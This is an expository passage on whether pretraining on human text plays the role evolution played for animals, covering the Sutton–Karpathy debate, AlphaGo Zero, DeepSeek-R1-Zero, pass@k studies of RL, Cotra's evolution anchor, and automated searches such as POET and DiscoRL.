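Engineers who automate the search for a reward still have to choose a measure of success, F, such as human judgments or test scores. Natural selection needs no such choice, because reproduction happens whether or not anyone measures it. A reward can score well on an engineered F because of errors in the judging or the tests. But F can be slower and more thorough than a reward, because it has to be calculated only once for each trained agent. Engineers can therefore use a long trial in varied conditions and have people examine how the agent got its results.

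## Does pretraining on human text do the job that evolution did for animals?

Pretraining does part of the job that evolution did for animals. It makes a language model competent enough to earn some reward when RL begins, much as evolution makes a newborn animal competent enough to survive while it learns. But the model becomes competent by imitating what people have written, so it starts with a large share of human culture, which no animal gets from its genes. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern RL, thinks imitating text is the wrong base for an intelligent agent, while Karpathy thinks it is the practical substitute for evolution.

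### The bitter lesson

Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) reviews chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, researchers built their own understanding into their programs. This helped for a while, but programs that relied on search or learning and used much more computation eventually did better. Sutton concluded that "the only thing that matters in the long run is the leveraging of computation".

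People who build language models often cite the essay, because their models improve as they use more computation. Sutton is not sure they should. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with Patel, he said that language models exploit enormous computation but also take in enormous amounts of human knowledge. He expects systems that get their data from experience to overtake them. Patel asked why engineers couldn't start with a language model and then let it learn from experience. Sutton replied that nothing rules this out in principle, but in practice it has always gone badly, perhaps because researchers get locked into the approach based on human knowledge. Even if researchers do get locked in, that is no reason to think a network that began with text would learn worse afterwards.

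Sutton's other argument is that pretraining can't give the network a prior. In RL, the right action is the one that leads to more reward, so an agent can find out whether it was right. It can also check its predictions about the world against what happens next. A language model in pretraining predicts what a person would say, and its predictions don't change anything. Sutton thinks a prior has to be about some truth, and he sees nothing in text prediction that makes one thing right to say and another wrong.

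Sutton also appeals to how infants and animals learn. Infants wave their hands and move their eyes without being given examples of the correct movements, and squirrels learn about the world without going to school. He thinks that understanding a squirrel would take researchers almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, and he calls language "just a small veneer on the surface". When Patel described how Arctic hunters learn to catch seals by copying their elders, Sutton agreed but considered such learning a small addition to trial and error.

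The songbirds described earlier only partly support this view. Nobody shows a young bird how to move its vocal muscles, so it learns the movements by trial and error, as Sutton would expect. But it gets the song from another bird, and without that song it would have no target to practise towards.

### A zebra and a keyboard

Karpathy (2025) responded to the interview a few days later in *Animals vs Ghosts*. He agreed with Sutton that animals don't learn from examples of correct actions, since no animal takes control of another's muscles to train it. He also agreed that human choices shape language models at every stage, and that nobody has a single clean algorithm that learns everything from experience.

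But he doubted that animals are evidence for such an algorithm. A baby zebra runs after its mother within a few dozen minutes of birth. It couldn't do this if it began by twitching its muscles at random, as an untrained RL policy does. Evolution must have prepared its brain, and much of what looks like learning in young animals may be maturation. Artificial networks with billions of weights need preparation too. Engineers aren't going to rerun evolution, but they do have a huge number of documents from the internet. Karpathy therefore calls pretraining "our crappy evolution" and offers it as one candidate solution to the problem of starting from nothing.

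He had run into that problem himself. He told Patel that in OpenAI's early years he worked on an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. It started with no knowledge, so it pressed keys and clicked more or less at random and almost never did anything that earned a reward. Engineers now build such agents on top of language models, and the agents work much better.

Suppose a task takes 20 steps, each step has ten options, only one of which is right, and the agent gets a reward only if all 20 choices are right. An agent that chooses at random will succeed once in 10²⁰ attempts, so in practice it never learns. If pretraining has raised the chance of a right choice to 80% per step, the agent succeeds in 1.2% of attempts. A batch of 16 attempts then has a 17% chance of containing at least one success for RL to reinforce.

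The zebra is weaker evidence for the comparison with evolution. A newborn zebra's running probably depends on circuits below the cortex, and evidence on newborns and cell types suggests that the cortex may start with little useful content. If so, evolution gives the zebra some working movements, a set of rewards and a learning algorithm that has not yet learned much, whereas pretraining gives a model grammar, facts and habits of reasoning, mixed together in the same weights.

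### How the two processes compare

| | Evolution | Pretraining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it passes on | A genome of under 0.8 gigabytes, from which a brain has to grow | The finished weights, about 140 gigabytes for a model with 70 billion of them |
| Signal | How many descendants an organism leaves | The error in predicting each word |
| Knowledge of the world | Mostly regularities that held for many generations | Languages, names, dates, arguments and techniques |
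| Source of reward | Built into the brain | None, until engineers add one for RL |
| Learning afterwards | The brain keeps changing throughout life | The weights usually stay fixed once people start using the model |

The sizes in the first row assume two bytes per weight. Pretraining also compresses the training text. Patel calculated that the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3, which trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), has room for about 0.07 bits per token. Karpathy calls the result a "hazy recollection" of the documents. Still, it includes specific facts such as the capital of France, while a zebra is not born knowing the layout of the savannah.

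Pretraining is much faster than evolution because it gets a more detailed signal. Selection acts on whole animals, whereas each word of text gives the model a correct answer to compare with its prediction, and gradient descent adjusts every weight to reduce the error. But this signal trains the model to predict what people wrote, whether or not they were right.

Pretraining, like evolution, also produces an ability to learn. Karpathy thinks pretraining does two separable things. It stores knowledge, and it builds circuits that recognise and complete patterns, including the circuits behind in-context learning. He suspects that the stored knowledge sometimes hinders agents, because they rely on it and do badly at things unlike anything on the internet.

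### What AlphaGo Zero did without

Sutton's favourite precedent comes from Go. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to predict strong human players' moves from about 30 million positions, then improved by playing against itself. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes a successor, AlphaGo Zero, that used no human games and began by playing at random. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had played Lee.

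AlphaGo Zero also had a better network and a better training method, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the human games. Two other comparisons come closer. A network of the same type, trained only to imitate human players, predicted expert moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was the stronger player within a day. AlphaGo Master used the same learning algorithm and network architecture as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games. After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat it 89–11. Master also had some hand-designed inputs, which may have held it back, but the outcome is what Sutton would predict.

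Go, however, is well suited to an agent that starts with no knowledge. One side wins every game, so even two players moving at random produce a winner whose moves can be reinforced. As the players improve, so do their opponents, and the difficulty rises at the right pace. An agent that presses keys at random on a web page has neither a guaranteed winner to learn from nor an opponent that improves with it. Karpathy also points out that Go is a simple, closed world, "essentially a harder version of tic tac toe", and a computer can simulate it millions of times with little computation.

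In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that AlphaGo Zero started with a great deal built in. Its designers supplied the rules of Go, a type of network suited to a grid and, most importantly, Monte Carlo tree search, a procedure that explores possible continuations before choosing a move. The program did not learn this procedure from data. Marcus concluded that AI needs more innate machinery, and suggested starting with ways of representing things like objects, places and causes.

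The program's ratings support him on the importance of search. With search, the 40-day version was rated 5,185 on the Elo scale for ranking players. Its network alone, choosing moves without looking ahead, was rated 3,055, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015. Training also relied on search, because the network learned to imitate the moves that search picked.

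Sutton can accept all of this. *The Bitter Lesson* recommends search as well as learning, because both improve with more computation, and tree search includes no knowledge of how to play Go well. Later work also removed one item from Marcus's list. MuZero, which DeepMind described in 2019, kept the tree search but learned its own model of the game to use in it, and matched its predecessor at Go without being able to look up the rules while planning. AlphaGo Zero fits the "genome as code" analogy well, because the machinery its designers built in could fit in a short program and nearly all its knowledge came from experience.

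### RL on a pretrained base

DeepSeek-R1-Zero has a similar name but a very different starting point. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek took a model already pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens and trained it with the RL method GRPO, without first giving it worked examples of reasoning. Simple rules set the reward by checking whether the final answer was correct and in the right format.

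On problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its answers became much longer, and it began to go back and check its own steps, though nobody had shown it how. The answers also mixed languages and were hard to read, so DeepSeek added some worked examples when it trained the version for public use.

The experiment counts against Sutton's claim that text prediction can't supply a prior. Once a reward defined a right answer, the pretrained model's knowledge proved useful for reaching one. The model was already right about one time in six before RL, so RL had many successes to reinforce. The experiment equally supports Sutton's view that experience is valuable, since the model learned a better way of working through RL than it had from imitation alone.

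In a smaller model, imitation did more than RL. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-weight Qwen model with RL, and it scored 47.0% on the same competition. Another copy, trained to imitate solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, scored 72.6%. This shows that imitating a skilled model can be more effective than RL alone, but it doesn't favour human text in particular, because DeepSeek-R1 had itself improved through RL.

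### Does RL add abilities or make old ones reliable?

If a pretrained model can already do everything that it does after RL, then pretraining supplied the abilities and RL only selected among them. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. This measure is called pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. For a model that solves a problem with probability p each time,

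pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a base model solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 2% of the time, and that after RL it solves A 90% of the time and never solves B. RL has raised its average success rate on a single attempt from 16% to 45%. With 256 attempts at each problem, though, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model can solve only A.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in several families of models and in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but base models caught up and usually overtook them as attempts increased. With a 32-billion-weight model on Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. A 7-billion-weight model could solve 19 of the 30 AIME problems both before and after RL, four only before, and none only after. Models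 trained to imitate a stronger model's solutions did solve problems that their base models could not.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found even starker evidence that RL can draw out what a model learned in pretraining. In *Spurious Rewards*, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random. Its score on the MATH-500 test rose by 21 points, compared with 29 when they rewarded correct answers. The model already tended to reason in computer code, which suited the problems, and training made it do so more often. Random rewards did little for models from other families, so the result depends on what a particular model picked up in pretraining.

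Pass@k gives credit for correct guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guesses at random has a 23% chance of finding the right one in 256 attempts and a 64% chance in 1,024. Yue and colleagues read some of the successful answers to hard problems and found sound reasoning behind most of them. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, checked more systematically, using another language model to grade the reasoning and counting an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. By this measure, the RL-trained model stayed ahead of its base model on AIME problems all the way to 1,024 attempts. The conclusion depends on the grader, which can make mistakes.

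RL may also need more time and more varied tasks than the models in the first study had. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, including logic puzzles, mathematics and code. The starting model failed some puzzles on every attempt, while the trained model solved them nearly every time. The gains were smallest on tasks the starting model already did well. The starting model had previously learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so it began with many reasoning habits.

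In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) designed an experiment in which a new skill would be easy to recognise. They invented functions that rearrange strings of letters, gave them meaningless names, and taught them to a model one at a time. They then used RL to train the model on problems that applied one function to the result of another. The model could then handle longer chains that it had never practised. Training it to imitate correct answers to the same problems didn't have this effect. RL therefore gave the model a general ability to combine functions it had already learned.

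Sutton complained to Patel that language models are a poor way to do science because nobody knows what they were trained on. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided this problem in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* by training small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems, so they knew what pretraining had contained. RL raised pass@128 by up to 42 points when its problems were slightly harder than those in pretraining, but added little when they were already easy for the model or far too hard. A model could also transfer its reasoning to another kind of story if about 1% of its pretraining had involved such stories, but not if almost none had.

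This explains most of the disagreement. RL on problems a model can nearly always solve given enough attempts adds no new ability, and can make rare solutions rarer. RL on problems just beyond the model's reach can build new abilities from old ones. When success is too unlikely, RL has nothing to reinforce, for the same reason that policy gradient methods are slow to make a rarely sampled action more likely. So pretraining largely determines where RL can begin, but doesn't set a fixed limit on what the model can learn.

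By 2026, models first trained on human text were also producing knowledge that no human text contained, such as the proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. This is hard to reconcile with an argument Sutton made in June, summarised in The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, that generative AI is incapable of real discovery because it imitates well but can't evaluate its own outputs. Sutton had given a partial answer in 2025, when he told Patel that mathematics is different because it consists of working out the consequences of known rules, while the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned. The proof doesn't contradict that narrower claim.

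### Oak Lab and the frozen weights

In July 2026 Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed left Keen Technologies, John Carmack's AI company, to found Oak Lab. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, says the lab aims to build an agent that keeps learning in real time on about 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses. The founders explained their plans in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), an interview with one of their investors.

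Their objection to pretraining there was milder than the one Sutton had made a year earlier. Sutton said there was nothing wrong with prior knowledge, and that it and learning "should be friends". Javed said that engineers could do as much pretraining as they liked, but that the "big disagreement" was that the weights stop changing once people start using the model. As an example of the learning he wants, he described people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. They can't walk at first, but over two or three years they can learn to walk again by watching their feet.

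Oak Lab's founders base their case for continual learning on what they call the big world hypothesis. The idea is that the world is far more complex than any agent, partly because it contains other agents, so an agent's knowledge will be a rough approximation. The agent should therefore keep adjusting that approximation to the part of the world it is in. For example, a new employee has to learn what particular clients like, which nobody could have taught in advance.

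This argument resembles the explanation for why natural selection favours learning when the best action varies from one life to the next. The same reasoning also favours building in whatever stays the same. Arithmetic and English grammar don't vary between clients, so an agent gains nothing by rediscovering them. The big world hypothesis is therefore a good reason to keep updating the weights, but it does little to undermine the case for pretraining.

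Sutton and Javed also reject synthetic data, the usual remedy for a shortage of human text. Javed argued that somebody has to decide which data are good, so progress still depends on human experts. To generate data for training a drone to navigate by echoes, as a bat does, an engineer would first need experts to work out what to simulate, whereas the drone could learn from its own flights. IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* (2026) reports that a model from Induction Labs, trained on experience it had discovered for itself, beat GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of work in a computer terminal. That gives some support to letting agents find their own data, but it would be evidence against pretraining only if the model had learned without human text.

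Changing the weights during use is difficult because of catastrophic forgetting, in which learning something new damages what a network learned earlier. Sutton calls this "totally curable" and proposes two measures. The first is to give every weight its own step size and have the network learn these sizes, so that most weights barely change with each new example. The second is to keep adding units with random weights and use training to determine which are useful. His group has published an algorithm of this second type, called continual backprop.

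An early version of that work, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare and colleagues, 2023), shows why networks might need it. The researchers trained a network on a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of picture apart. With ordinary training, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a simple linear classifier. The network had gradually become less able to learn. Sutton argues that ordinary training uses up the variety in the initial random weights, and that continual backprop restores that variety. The method borrows variation and selection from evolution, but applies them to the parts of a single network while it is learning.

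None of this yet competes with language models. Javed admits that current technology can't support a trillion weights on 20 watts, since just keeping them in memory would probably take more. He also expects the new methods to perform worse at first, which he thinks is why large companies won't pursue them. He doubts that engineers can apply the new algorithms to an existing model, because a network has to learn how to learn from the beginning. If he is right, a designer can't postpone the choice between the two approaches by pretraining now and adding continual learning later.

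### What each side would build

Sutton's agent would have a policy, a value function, a way of perceiving its current situation, and a model that predicts the consequences of its actions. The reward would depend on the purpose, with an additional reward for understanding the environment better. Rewards alone carry little information, so the agent would learn its model of the world from everything it senses. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* outlines how such an agent would develop more abstract knowledge in five steps. For a squirrel trying to rob a bird feeder, they might go like this:

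1. Form a feature that seems worth noticing, such as being on the branch above the feeder.
2. Set the subtask of getting there.
3. Learn an option, meaning a course of behaviour that accomplishes the subtask.
4. Learn a model of where the option leads and what happens on the way.
5. Plan with that model, for instance by combining the climb with a jump.

The squirrel's designer would not have to know anything about branches. Sutton also does not expect every such agent to start from nothing, because engineers could train one and copy it. He told Patel that copying would be "a huge savings" and much more important than learning from people. Like a language model, and unlike any animal, each copy would start with a vast set of trained weights, but these would come from another agent's experience, including the consequences of its actions.

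Karpathy would keep human text as the starting point and add more of what animals have, such as curiosity, play against other agents, and culture. He describes today's models as "ghosts", imperfect replicas of human documents, and says they may become more like animals or may stay permanently different from them, as aeroplanes are from birds. He attaches "double digit percent uncertainty" to both his support for borrowing from animals and his view of the bitter lesson.

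The experiments suggest that the choice between pretraining on human text and training from scratch depends on how much reward an untrained agent can expect. If it sometimes succeeds and can easily practise many times, as in Go, it can start from scratch and may perform better as a result. If success requires a long run of correct choices, the agent needs to start out competent, and human text is the richest source of that competence so far. The text also passes on human errors and habits, which lack the long record of survival that instincts have.

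Karpathy wants researchers to find ways to remove much of a model's memorised knowledge while keeping what he calls the "cognitive core", the part that reasons and solves problems. This would bring pretraining closer to evolution in one respect, because the genome's small size forces evolution to leave most knowledge out. But an engineer would have to decide what to remove, and it isn't clear how far a model's ability to reason can be separated from the facts it learned to reason about.

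## Can a search modelled on evolution design a general learning algorithm?

Automated searches have found learning algorithms, including one that trains game-playing agents better than the rules experts had written. But none of these searches started from almost nothing, as evolution did. A search that did might need trillions of times more computation than anyone has used to train an AI. The successful searches either start from human designs and follow gradients, or use a language model that is already good at programming. They therefore give some support to both the "evolution as training" analogy and Byrnes's alternative, in which engineers write the learning algorithm.

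### The price of rerunning evolution

The best-known estimate of what such a search would take comes from Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a report on how much computation it might take to train an AI that transforms the economy. Cotra called the estimate the evolution anchor. It is the product of two rough guesses:

- Animals with neurons have existed for about 600 million years, or around 10¹⁶ seconds.
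- At any moment about 10²¹ animals were alive, each with a nervous system like a nematode worm's, which does the equivalent of 10⁴ arithmetic operations a second. Together they did 10²⁵ operations a second.

Multiplying the worms' combined rate of computation by 600 million years gives 10⁴¹ operations. Including animals with bigger brains hardly changes the figure. Seven billion people, at 10¹⁵ operations a second each, would perform 7 × 10²⁴ operations a second, which is fewer than the worms perform, and humans did not exist for most of that period.

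| | Arithmetic operations |
| --- | --- |
| Training AlphaStar, a program that plays StarCraft, in 2019 | 10²³ |
| One human brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁴ |
| The largest AI training runs of 2025 (outside estimates) | about 5 × 10²⁶ |
| All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ |

If each second of evolution takes 10²⁵ operations to simulate, the largest training runs of 2025 would cover 50 seconds. A run 20 times larger would cover less than 17 minutes. Energy is an obstacle too. Current AI chips do very roughly 10¹² operations per joule, so 10⁴¹ operations would take about as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun in thousands of years.

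If engineers already had a learning algorithm as good as the brain's, running it for a lifetime would take about 10²⁴ operations (the table's second row), far fewer than they use on a large model today. Finding the algorithm by evolution's method, instead of by thinking of it, would raise the total to 10⁴¹ (the last row).

Cotra thought the anchor was probably too high. By its logic, AlphaStar, trained with as much computation as evolution used in a hundredth of a second, should have been about as capable as the first jellyfish-like animals, yet it played a complicated strategy game very well. She also expected engineers to improve on natural selection in simple ways. The number of worms depends on how many the environment can feed, not on how many a search needs. Whether a worm reproduces depends heavily on luck, whereas an engineer can test directly for the desired ability. She gave about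 a 10% chance that the methods of 2020 would need more computation than the anchor.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, had made a similar calculation from the number of neurons in the world's insects. They concluded that a computer would need to do between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations a second to rerun a billion years of evolution in one year, or about 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ in all. The range is so wide mainly because nobody knows how much detail a simulated neuron needs. They also listed further waste that an engineer could avoid. Much of selection went into things like the contest between immune systems and parasites. Greater intelligence was often a disadvantage, because a bigger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that are always fatal. Shulman and Bostrom thought that avoiding such waste might reduce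 the total by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and saw no good way to decide between these figures. A reduction of 10 would still leave Cotra's estimate at 10³¹ operations, some 20,000 times the largest training runs of 2025, while a reduction of 25 would bring it down to 10¹⁶, which a laptop could do in hours.

Both estimates cover only nervous systems. A simulation would also have to compute bodies and a world for them to live in, which natural evolution did not. An abstract world might add little computation, but an accurate physical one could easily require more than the brains.

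### Planets where intelligence never evolved

The anchor also assumes that one rerun would be enough. Suppose that evolution produces human-level intelligence on only one suitable planet in a million. Intelligent beings on that planet, like people on Earth, would see only successes in their past, because no such beings exist on the other 999,999 planets to record the failures. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect. An engineer who copied the process would need about a million attempts, and the expected computation would rise from 10⁴¹ to 10⁴⁷.

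How far it undermines the estimate depends on an unsettled question in philosophy. The hypotheses that one planet in a million succeeds and that one in ten does might seem equally likely at first. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, people should reason as if they were a random sample from all observers. Every evolved observer comes from a planet that succeeded under either hypothesis, so finding oneself on such a planet doesn't favour either. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, one's own existence also favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. The second hypothesis implies 100,000 times as many inhabited planets, so it becomes 100,000 times as likely as the first. Many people find it suspicious that this assumption supports such a strong conclusion about biology without any biological evidence.

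Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, the useful evidence comes from things that observers would not necessarily find. Octopus intelligence is one example, because people would exist whether or not octopuses were clever. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a small wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, and octopuses have since evolved memory and tool use independently. Crows have too, and one bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. This suggests that evolving a fairly clever animal from one with a simple nervous system doesn't take extraordinary luck. Evolving the first nervous system might still take such luck, as might going from crow-level to human-level intelligence.

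The timing of intelligence on Earth is also evidence of how many improbable steps it required. If intelligence requires n steps, each so improbable that it would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable, few planets complete them all in time. Among those that do, the chance of finishing within a fraction f of the habitable period is fⁿ. Intelligence arrived about 80% of the way through Earth's habitable period. With seven such steps, 21% of successful planets would finish that early, and with 20 steps only about 1% would. So there were probably few hard steps, though this doesn't limit how hard each one was.

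AI research has since produced better evidence than either clue. Its progress doesn't have this bias, because people would be here to see the result whether engineers succeeded or failed. This progress already shows that methods using far less computation than evolution can produce many abilities, including language and mathematics. It can't show how much computation evolution's own method would have needed to find them.

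### Four arguments against the search

The cost is one reason to doubt that anyone will build AGI by evolution's method. Byrnes gave others in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), which argues against the "evolution as training" path. On that path, people write an outer search, the search does most of the design work, and the inner algorithm it finds is the AGI, which works with the search switched off. Byrnes expected AGI to meet at most two of these three conditions. In particular, he thought it would probably have to keep updating its weights to think through a new problem, as he believes people do.

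He argued from engineering history that people have always designed learning algorithms themselves. He named convolutional networks, PPO and temporal-difference learning (a way of training value functions), and wrote that "none of them were discovered by an automated search over a space of algorithms". His explanation was that automated design suits programs that take little compute to run and are too complicated to write by hand. An image classifier, for example, runs in milliseconds but has to capture what every sort of truck looks like. A learning algorithm, by contrast, may run for weeks on a supercomputer and is simple enough to write by hand, since it rests on a few principles such as following a gradient or expecting that things seen once will turn up again.

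The length of those runs is a separate problem. Byrnes thought that an early AGI would need weeks or months, perhaps more than a year, to build up a common-sense understanding of the world. A search that has to wait a month to score each candidate gets 120 scores in ten years. If each score shows only whether the candidate is better or worse than the last, that is 120 bits, which is enough to choose a dozen settings with a thousand options each but far too little to design an algorithm from scratch. In practice, programmers would look at what went wrong and fix it instead of waiting. Evolution got round the delay by testing an enormous number of animals at once, which is why matching it would take so much computation. Cotra's other estimates show how much the delay matters. Her median was 10³¹ operations when she assumed that judging a model's behaviour in training took about half a minute,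 and 10³⁸ when she assumed that it took about a year.

A search could avoid the wait by finding an inner algorithm that already understands the world and can go on learning by itself. Byrnes objected that engineers would then have to solve the same problem twice, because the outer algorithm must build up knowledge during training and the inner one must do so afterwards by different means. The two aims, knowledge and the ability to learn, also conflict. If the search rewards a model for answering questions about a biology textbook it has just read, a model that already knew biology would score just as well without learning anything. The human genome is too small to hold the textbook, so evolution had no such shortcut and had to produce learners.

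The last argument is that an AGI might run orders of magnitude faster if its programmers understood the inner algorithm than if a search found it. A neural network mostly multiplies matrices. If the algorithm needs to sort a list, and the programmers don't know that, the search will have to build a sorting method out of matrix multiplications. That might be many times slower than ordinary code, which can use the chip's own instructions for comparing numbers. A team that understood the algorithm could write each part in the form that suits it.

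Byrnes thought that the second-to-last of these was the weakest, because he couldn't rule out an inner algorithm that both knows things and learns.

### Clune's AI-generating algorithms

Jeff Clune, a computer scientist then at Uber AI Labs, drew the opposite conclusion from the same history. In *AI-GAs* (2019), he argued that learned components keep replacing hand-designed ones in machine learning, much like Sutton's argument in *The Bitter Lesson*. He expected the same to happen to the design of learning systems themselves. By 2019, an automated search had already found the best-performing network architecture on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition that human designers had worked on for years.

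He called the alternative the manual path, in which researchers must discover every component that intelligence needs and then combine them. He listed dozens of candidates, including attention, memory, curiosity and planning, and noted that even the most ambitious projects had combined only about six to thirteen. A component that works well with some others may fail with the rest, and forty components with three versions each can be combined in about 10¹⁹ ways.

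An AI-generating algorithm would learn all this instead. Clune divided the task into three pillars: searching for network architectures, searching for learning algorithms, and generating the environments in which agents learn. He thought this path was more likely than manual design to reach general AI first, though he was very uncertain, and he expected hand-designed systems to be more useful in the meantime.

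Environments are the hardest pillar, because nobody knows what to reward an environment for. Rewarding whatever raises intelligence fails at the start, just as an attempt to breed intelligent life by giving bacteria IQ tests would fail because every bacterium would score zero and selection could not favour any of them. A measure can also exclude the work that would lead to the goal. Microwave ovens came out of radar research, which a prize for heating food faster would not have funded. Clune concluded that the search should be open-ended, meaning it has no fixed goal and keeps producing new problems along with their solutions. Evolution does this too, as when trees created a niche for vines and gazelles created one for cheetahs.

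Agents that compete with one another create some of the problems they learn to solve, but only within a fixed world. For example, a program that plays Go against itself won't learn to write poetry, however long it plays.

### Obstacle courses that get harder by themselves

Clune's example of the third pillar is an algorithm called POET, which Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, tested on a simulated two-legged walker. A handful of numbers describes each obstacle course: the height of its stumps, the width of its gaps, the size and number of its steps, and the roughness of the ground. POET starts with flat ground and an untrained network to control the walker. It then repeats three operations:

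1. Create new courses by randomly changing the numbers that describe existing ones, but only those on which the walker already scores at least 200. Keep a new course only if a current walker scores between 50 and 300 on it, so that it is neither hopeless nor trivial, and give priority to unusual ones.
2. Train each walker on its own course, using evolution strategies.
3. Try the walkers on one another's courses. If a visitor does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.

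A walker solves a course if it reaches the end with a score of at least 230. POET produced and solved courses with wide gaps, rugged slopes and high stumps. The researchers then trained new walkers directly on one course of each kind, five times each, with the same evolution strategies. The best scores were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. Walkers lost 100 points for falling, so these ones learned to go forward to the first serious obstacle and stand still until time ran out. A curriculum that moved gradually towards the target course didn't solve the hardest courses either.

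The third operation, transferring walkers between courses, explains much of the difference. A walker that has settled into a poor habit can't easily lose it through more training on the same course, but a walker trained on another course may not have the habit. Wang and colleagues found that these transfers were essential, and nobody could have predicted which courses would prepare a walker for which others.

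POET is good evidence that a search can find a better curriculum than a designer who heads straight for the goal. It is much weaker evidence about AGI, because people chose the walker's body, its network, its reward and the training method. The courses could also contain only features that their numerical descriptions could encode, so POET could not have produced a door or a swimming pool, however long it ran. Clune hoped to remove this limit by having a neural network generate the environments. In an early experiment, such a network learned to produce training images that a person would not recognise as digits. Another network learned to recognise handwritten digits four times faster from these images than from real ones.

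### DiscoRL

Byrnes's claim about learning algorithms was already slightly out of date when he made it. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) had used a search to find an RL rule. The search ran entirely in toy environments, yet agents that used the rule learned to play Atari games to some extent. Byrnes had allowed for such cases by adding that any exceptions had not led to state-of-the-art results.

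That changed in 2025, when several of the same researchers published DiscoRL in *Nature*. An RL algorithm needs a rule for learning from experience, such as the Q-learning update described earlier. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) replaced the handwritten rule with a neural network, which they called the meta-network. It receives the agent's predictions and rewards, and its output determines how the agent should change. The search for good weights for this network went as follows:

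1. Give the meta-network random weights, so that at first it teaches agents nothing useful.
2. Start a large population of agents, each in its own environment, and let all of them learn by the meta-network's rule.
3. Measure how well the agents perform, and calculate how a small change to each weight of the meta-network would have improved their performance.
4. Adjust the meta-network accordingly and repeat.

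The agents also make predictions whose meaning the researchers did not define. In ordinary RL, a designer chooses an output to estimate future reward, but here the search determined what the outputs would represent. The researchers found that some predicted large rewards, while others predicted how uncertain the agent's policy would soon become.

The team ran the search on 57 Atari games and called the resulting rule Disco57. A reader's *Paper Notes* (2026) on the article give its score on those games as 13.86, higher than that of any earlier hand-designed rule. The score is an average over the middle half of the games, on a scale where 1 is the level of a human tester. Because a search could easily find a rule that suits only Atari, the team also tested Disco57 on games that the search had not used. New agents trained with it did well on ProcGen, a set of games whose levels change every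 time, and on Crafter, a survival game. In NetHack, a complicated dungeon game, the rule came third in a comparison with competition entries. A second search, which added ProcGen and a set of three-dimensional mazes to the Atari games, produced a stronger rule called Disco103.

This refutes the claim that people have to invent every good learning algorithm. It also weakens the argument from slow runs, which is based on the assumption that the search gets one fact from each completed life. DiscoRL's search uses a gradient, which shows how to change every weight in the meta-network, and it draws on hundreds of agents at once. But calculating backwards through the agents' learning takes a lot of memory. The method suits games, where a better rule soon raises the score. It would be much harder to apply to a skill whose benefits take months to appear.

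People still designed the agents' networks, decided that agents would have a policy and predictions, chose the games whose scores served as rewards, and wrote the outer search. That search resembled evolution in having a population and an outer loop, but it used gradient descent instead of random mutation. The finished rule is general in that it can train agents for many games. Each of those agents is still a specialist, and nobody has used the rule to train an AGI.

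Researchers don't yet know which kind of search is best for designing learning algorithms. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) complained of a "severe lack of comparison" between the methods.

### A learner that nobody wrote

In-context learning comes closer to what Byrnes thought unlikely. For example, a prompt might list five dates, each followed by the same date in a newly invented format, and end with a sixth date alone. A language model will usually convert the sixth date correctly. It has learned the format from the five examples without any change to its weights.

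Clune had described how to produce such learners deliberately, and Lange and Sprekeler used the same method for their gambling networks. An outer loop rewards a network for learning many different tasks. The weights stay fixed during each task, so the network must store what it learns in its activations, the temporary signals that pass between its neurons.

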